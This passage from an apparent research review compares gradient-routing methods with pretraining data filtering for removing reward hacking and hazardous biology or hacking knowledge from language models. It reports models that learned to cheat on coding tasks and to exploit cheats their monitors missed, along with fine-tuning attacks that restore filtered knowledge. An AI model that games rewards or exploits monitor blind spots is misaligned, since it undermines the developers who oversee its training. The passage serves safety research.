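| GRAFT, both adapters on | 39.6% | 27.2% | 8.7% | 67.0% |
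| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 9.9% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 68.9% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated in a way that the Countdown puzzles didn't allow, so the forget adapter had learned something broader than a single trick. Deleting the adapter removed the added tendency to cheat. But this generalisation was limited, because the model with both adapters cheated about as rarely as the starting model on four of the five versions of the prompt that were less like those in training.

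### A small model in six environments, and a larger one

The researchers also built six simple environments for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. On colour questions it earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each of four emphasis words it used, but the monitor detected only three of those words. The monitors in the other environments had similar gaps. In these environments, anchor steps used the same tasks but penalised flagged attempts, so the monitor did influence a minority of the rewards.

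When the researchers penalised flagged attempts or left them out of training, the model almost stopped cheating in detectable ways but often cheated in undetectable ones. With GRAFT, it cheated least and still improved at the intended tasks. GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the detectable cheating.

Anchor steps were more important here than for Countdown, where leaving them out made no significant difference. Without them, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in another. The researchers chose environments where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

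The largest test used ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on attempts by frontier models at long programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating attempts. Only the forget adapter learned from the labelled examples. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks whose grading had exploitable flaws.

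The GRAFT model never cheated when a prompt told it to look for shortcuts, while the control without routing cheated on about 80 per cent of tasks. A model trained only on the honest attempts cheated on about 30 per cent, the same rate as the model before fine-tuning, and solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model. The researchers note that a model that won't cheat when told to is failing to follow instructions, so the result shows a strong effect on the tendency to cheat, not that the model is desirable as a product.

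Surprisingly, GRAFT reduced cheating below the level of a model that had never trained on cheating. Co-adaptation might explain this. The retain adapter learned from honest examples while running alongside a forget adapter that made cheating more likely. It may have learned to counteract that effect, and would still make cheating less likely after the forget adapter was deleted. The paper doesn't test this.

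Under ordinary prompts, the results were less clear. Most methods, including the control without routing, led to cheating on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks. The control also solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. The researchers trained only one model per method, and with 99 tasks the margins of error are wide.

### Why undetected cheating might not stick

Unflagged cheating trains both adapters, yet little of it survived deletion in most of these experiments. Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons.

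The model may try fewer undetectable cheats. Once it reliably earns the reward through a detectable method, finding another would add little reward. This explanation fits the Countdown runs, in which the undetectable kinds never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning test, where the set of examples never changed, or the small environments in which the model kept producing undetectable cheats throughout training.

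Undetected cheats may also produce smaller updates, an effect the researchers call inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes every kind of cheating likely, the model has little left to learn from an undetected cheat. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used this effect on its own. They trained one adapter on an unwanted trait and froze it. They then trained a second adapter, with the first attached, on data showing both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and discarded the first. Across nine setups, the basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted traits but also weakened the wanted ones.

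Their method can keep a model from learning a new skill as well as a tendency. In one setup, every training answer was in enciphered French, and the models learned French without reliably learning the cipher. In Ward and colleagues' fine-tuning test, however, GRAFT outperformed a frozen adapter of this kind. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's performance, though the comparison used only one run per method.

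The remaining explanation is what Ward and colleagues call absorption, meaning that the retain adapter receives a smaller share of whatever update is left. Cloud and colleagues used the word more broadly, to describe how a specialised region reduces the error and so weakens the gradient everywhere else. Their usage is close to what Ward and colleagues call inoculation.

In the two-branch network y = a·x + b·x, a and b always get equal gradients, however much b has learned, so b can shrink the update but can't get a larger share of it. In an MLP, some hidden units could get a larger share, because the gradient of a unit's output weights is proportional to the unit's activation. Units that already respond strongly to cheating would therefore change more when the model trains on another cheat.

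If absorption in this sense were strong, cheating attempts should produce clearly larger gradients in the forget adapter than in the retain adapter. Shilov and colleagues found such a separation between Spanish and English, but Ward and colleagues found no strong separation in exploratory runs in small environments. This is evidence against absorption as the main reason GRAFT works, but it isn't decisive, because Ward and colleagues give no figures for those runs and the size of a gradient doesn't show its direction.

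The finding also means that good performance despite missing labels isn't enough to show absorption in the narrow sense, because smaller updates could have the same effect. This applies to GRAM's earlier results with half of the labels missing, which Roland and colleagues attributed to absorption.

### Where routing fails

GRAFT can remove undetected cheating only if what the forget adapter learns from detected cases also covers the others. In three of the small environments, the researchers swapped which kinds of cheating the monitor could and couldn't detect. GRAFT still mostly eliminated cheating in two of them, but in the third, an addition task, the finished model cheated about 60 per cent of the time. Based on the paper's figures for the untrained model, the swapped monitor would have recognised only about a fifth of the initial cheating there.

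Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills. Honest attempts train both adapters, so the forget adapter may hold some of what the model learns about the intended task. In the small environments, models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a reward penalty. In the four programming variants where the Countdown model hardly cheated, deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, and there was almost no extra cheating to remove.

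Training also fails when the model with both adapters cheats on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in a version of a sorting task in which the model didn't distinguish prompts that rewarded cheating from those that didn't. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

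Hu and colleagues say the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning tests, the monitors followed fixed rules and each task took a single response. Commercial training would probably use language models as monitors, and their errors may interact with routing differently. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing, weighing faster learning of the intended task against the risk of teaching undetected cheating.

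## Data filtering as the alternative, and what neither method prevents

Routing methods let a model learn from dangerous text and try to confine what it learns to parameters that the developer can remove. Data filtering leaves the text out of the training set, so it needs no masks or modules. Its success depends on how much dangerous text the filter misses and how easily someone can later teach the model what the filter removed.

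### Filtering text on dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning information relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on related subjects, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and removed about half. Reviewing the whole collection this way would add less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

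On a labelled test set, the word list flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the strong filter also discards a lot of harmless text.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original questions, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each answer. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on both:

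| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter, then weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic papers, more than ten times as much as the best post-hoc defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that disrupts how a model processes harmful text.

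Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, so the model lost a third of its original margin over guessing. Scores on general tests did not drop significantly. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and did not test whether the effect survives fine-tuning.

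High test scores did not guarantee that the researchers' classifiers would filter well. A small fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and a large prompted model 0.96, where F1 accounts for both missed documents and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Yet when the large model double-checked the small one's choices, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used for testing.

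Little is public about filtering in commercial models. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could do this work but are very secretive about it. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a clean test of pretraining filters, because it shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

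### Filtering single tokens

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the language model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

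One version of token filtering ignores the loss on medical tokens, like a gradient mask that covers the whole network. The model still reads these tokens, but no parameter learns to predict them. The other version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and became slightly worse at biology.

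The token classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels about 11 per cent of the time. Adding a few more random errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Nardo's argument for routing

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, September 2025) argues that routing is less affected by labeling mistakes than filtering is. The argument has three premises: some dangerous text will always go unlabeled, a capable model will learn from that text, and the rest of the network does not need to learn dangerous knowledge if a designated part already stores it.

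The classifiers' errors support the first premise, but they matter less than the experiments Nardo cites might suggest. In Cloud and colleagues' story experiment, routing beat filtering when a quarter or half of the forget stories had labels. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2 per cent of the text it was meant to catch, because its designers accepted many false alarms. A developer with text to spare can do the same. Still, when Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's real topic labels, masking gave a better trade-off than even their strict filter.

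For the second premise, Nardo imagines a perfect predictor that would work out any dangerous fact that helped it predict the text left after filtering, and suspects that leading language models behave similarly. The clearest measurement comes from protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. It measures how well each model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered data and by 0.071 with filtered data. The filtered models therefore gained about 36 per cent as much on viruses they had never seen. On other proteins, they gained as much as the unfiltered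 models.

Larger models therefore infer some of what is missing, but in these tests they also fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. The same trend appeared in language models, both in Rathi and Radford's tests and in the GRAM experiments. It may not continue, because Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators already produce unsafe pictures after training on data with none that the filter considered unsafe, and that changing the filter did not alter this.

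This premise supports routing only where filtering has missed dangerous text. If a model can work out a dangerous fact from truly harmless science, a routed model can too, because the harmless text also trains the parameters that remain after deletion.

### Does a designated store relieve the rest?

Nardo's last premise is that a model has "no pressure to duplicate" dangerous knowledge elsewhere if the store is always available. A commenter, "the gears to ascension", called this the main crux. The commenter expected gradients passing back through the store to train the same knowledge into earlier layers, and gave a probability of about 63 per cent that the whole network would still learn the unwanted behaviour noticeably better than with filtering. The commenter added that a stop-gradient behind the store might help. In a later copy of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*,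 the comment ends with a note that the commenter had misread the post, which described experiments already done.

The withdrawal doesn't settle the question, because the path the commenter described exists. Shilov and colleagues' parameter masks block it for labelled text, more thoroughly than the suggested stop-gradient would. The path stays open for unlabelled text, but very little Spanish leaked in their experiment. This is strong evidence against the commenter's prediction, at least for small models and an easily separated subject.

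The other parameters still face some pressure to learn, because absorption can begin only once the store has learned something useful, and until then they learn too. In GRAM's test with half the labels missing, a short round of relearning erased most of its lead over filtering. *Pristine Models* (2026), which trains a detachable branch to hold unsafe knowledge, also reports that such knowledge is poorly isolated unless training explicitly controls how the model divides it between the branch and the other parameters.

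Nardo adds that if the store is too small, some of the knowledge will end up in other parameters. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masks kept labelled articles from training those parameters, so a store too small for biology weakened the full model instead.

Another commenter objected that leading developers care most about performance, where filtering does better. Later results support the point about performance, since both selective gradient masking and GRAM did somewhat worse than filtering on general text. The same commenter thought routing's main benefit was that it can be used when few labels exist.

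Nardo also gives two reasons for routing that don't depend on labelling errors. With 16 categories of dangerous knowledge, a developer would need 65,536 filtered models to offer every combination, but only one routed model. A developer could also turn a store down gradually and watch how the model's behaviour changes. If the store held what the model knows about safety tests, this might reveal whether the model deliberately performs badly on them. GRAM has since tested the first idea on four subjects. The second remains a proposal, since nobody has shown that training can isolate that kind of knowledge.

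### Knowledge that legitimate science also teaches

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of GRAM that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or routing to separate cleanly. In its filtering experiment, an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how filtering out one subject affects a neighbouring one. Removing the most medical fifth of the training text for a one-billion-parameter model raised its loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 1.27. Its loss rose about a third as much (0.44) on biology answers, and by only 0.03 on general questions. A developer who filters out virology should expect similar damage to the model's knowledge of related sciences.

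Filtering is also less effective for narrow behaviours than for broad fields of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because scientific knowledge depends on precise facts from relatively few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without learning any particular facts. Routing may have an advantage here, since in Ward and colleagues' fine-tuning test it reduced cheating more than training only on honest attempts did.

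### Learning it back

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation for ten thousand steps of fine-tuning on the *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than 100 dollars. Fine-tuning their own protein models on the missing families restored the lost performance at every model size, for at most about 80 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

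The data may be harder to get than the computation. *Deep Ignorance* notes that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and predicts that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This difficulty gives no protection where the data are already public, as most protein sequences are.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make relearning slower. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. These steps changed all the parameters, so the method confines nothing to a particular place. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each billion-parameter model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers:

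| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the requirement twentyfold. As a side effect, biology loss rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone, but medical loss rose three times as much.

The tiny figure for filtering is based on loss, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so the attacker's papers may have taught the filtered model their style and format as well as medicine, helping it catch up quickly in loss. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi found that the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack,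 although by then it was no better protected than a token-filtered model.

No method guarantees that a model will be slow to learn the information it lacks. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that the absence of information from a model does not by itself determine how fast the model can learn it. They also show that the apparent advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear under a different attack.

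### Information in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if someone supplies them in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers wrote 1,000 questions on hazardous biology that a non-expert could answer only with the matching paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking failed even then, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination of them withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

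Deleting a module leaves the same gap, since the remaining parameters keep the general ability to read and reason. This can be useful to a company that runs its own model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests letting trusted users connect the model to a restricted database, so that it can help them with a subject filtered out of its training data.

### Models that keep learning

A more capable model might search for the missing knowledge, derive it from general science, or go on learning after release. In their online discussion of GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reply that this objection applies equally to data filtering, and that both methods remain useful. If someone feeds a closed model large amounts of virology, they argue, its developer can monitor the material and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions. They also argue that making a model derive the knowledge again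 is never worse than letting it learn virology in training, because the user has to pay to process perhaps millions of tokens for the model to derive it.

The second point holds for any model, but the burden will shrink as models read more at once. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro already accepts a million tokens. The first point depends on the developer seeing the prompts, which is impossible once the weights are public. Roland and colleagues also limit their answer to knowledge in the prompt and don't address a model whose weights keep changing.

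Further training can unintentionally restore lost knowledge. *No Safe Dose* reports that fine-tuning image models on only safe pictures raised their rate of unsafe output, regardless of the data they were first trained on. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* did not show this effect.

Routing offers a partial remedy while the developer controls the training. Jin and colleagues restored the hazardous experts to their mixture-of-experts model, fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary material, and then removed those experts again. The router had sent hazardous tokens to them, so removing them also removed most of what the model had relearned. The reduced model retained less hazardous knowledge than any other usable method left, and it still gained general skill. Someone who receives only the reduced model doesn't have the hazardous experts, so the remaining parameters would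 learn from any dangerous material in later training.

### A deleted module and one that is only switched off

While a model runs on its developer's servers, users can't tell whether the developer has deleted a module or switched it off. The difference matters once someone else has the weights:

| How the developer withholds the knowledge | What a user of the developer's service can do | What someone with the weights can do |
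|---|---|---|
| Filters the training data | Supply the knowledge in prompts | Supply it in prompts or by fine-tuning |
| Deletes the module | The same | The same, starting from whatever leaked into the other parameters |
| Switches the module off | The same | Switch it back on |

A developer therefore has to delete the module before publishing the weights. The public copy then resembles a filtered model, and an attacker has to find data and retrain the copy.

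Theft is harder to plan for. A developer who sells the full version to vetted laboratories has to keep the modules, and a thief who copies the complete model gets them too. Training checkpoints also contain the modules, so deleting the modules from the final version is not enough. Since the modules are small, a developer could store them separately from the core under tighter security and load them only on machines that serve approved users.

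Filtering avoids this risk only if the developer never builds a full version. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a capable one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing subject. The capable model would need the same protection as a routed model with its modules attached.
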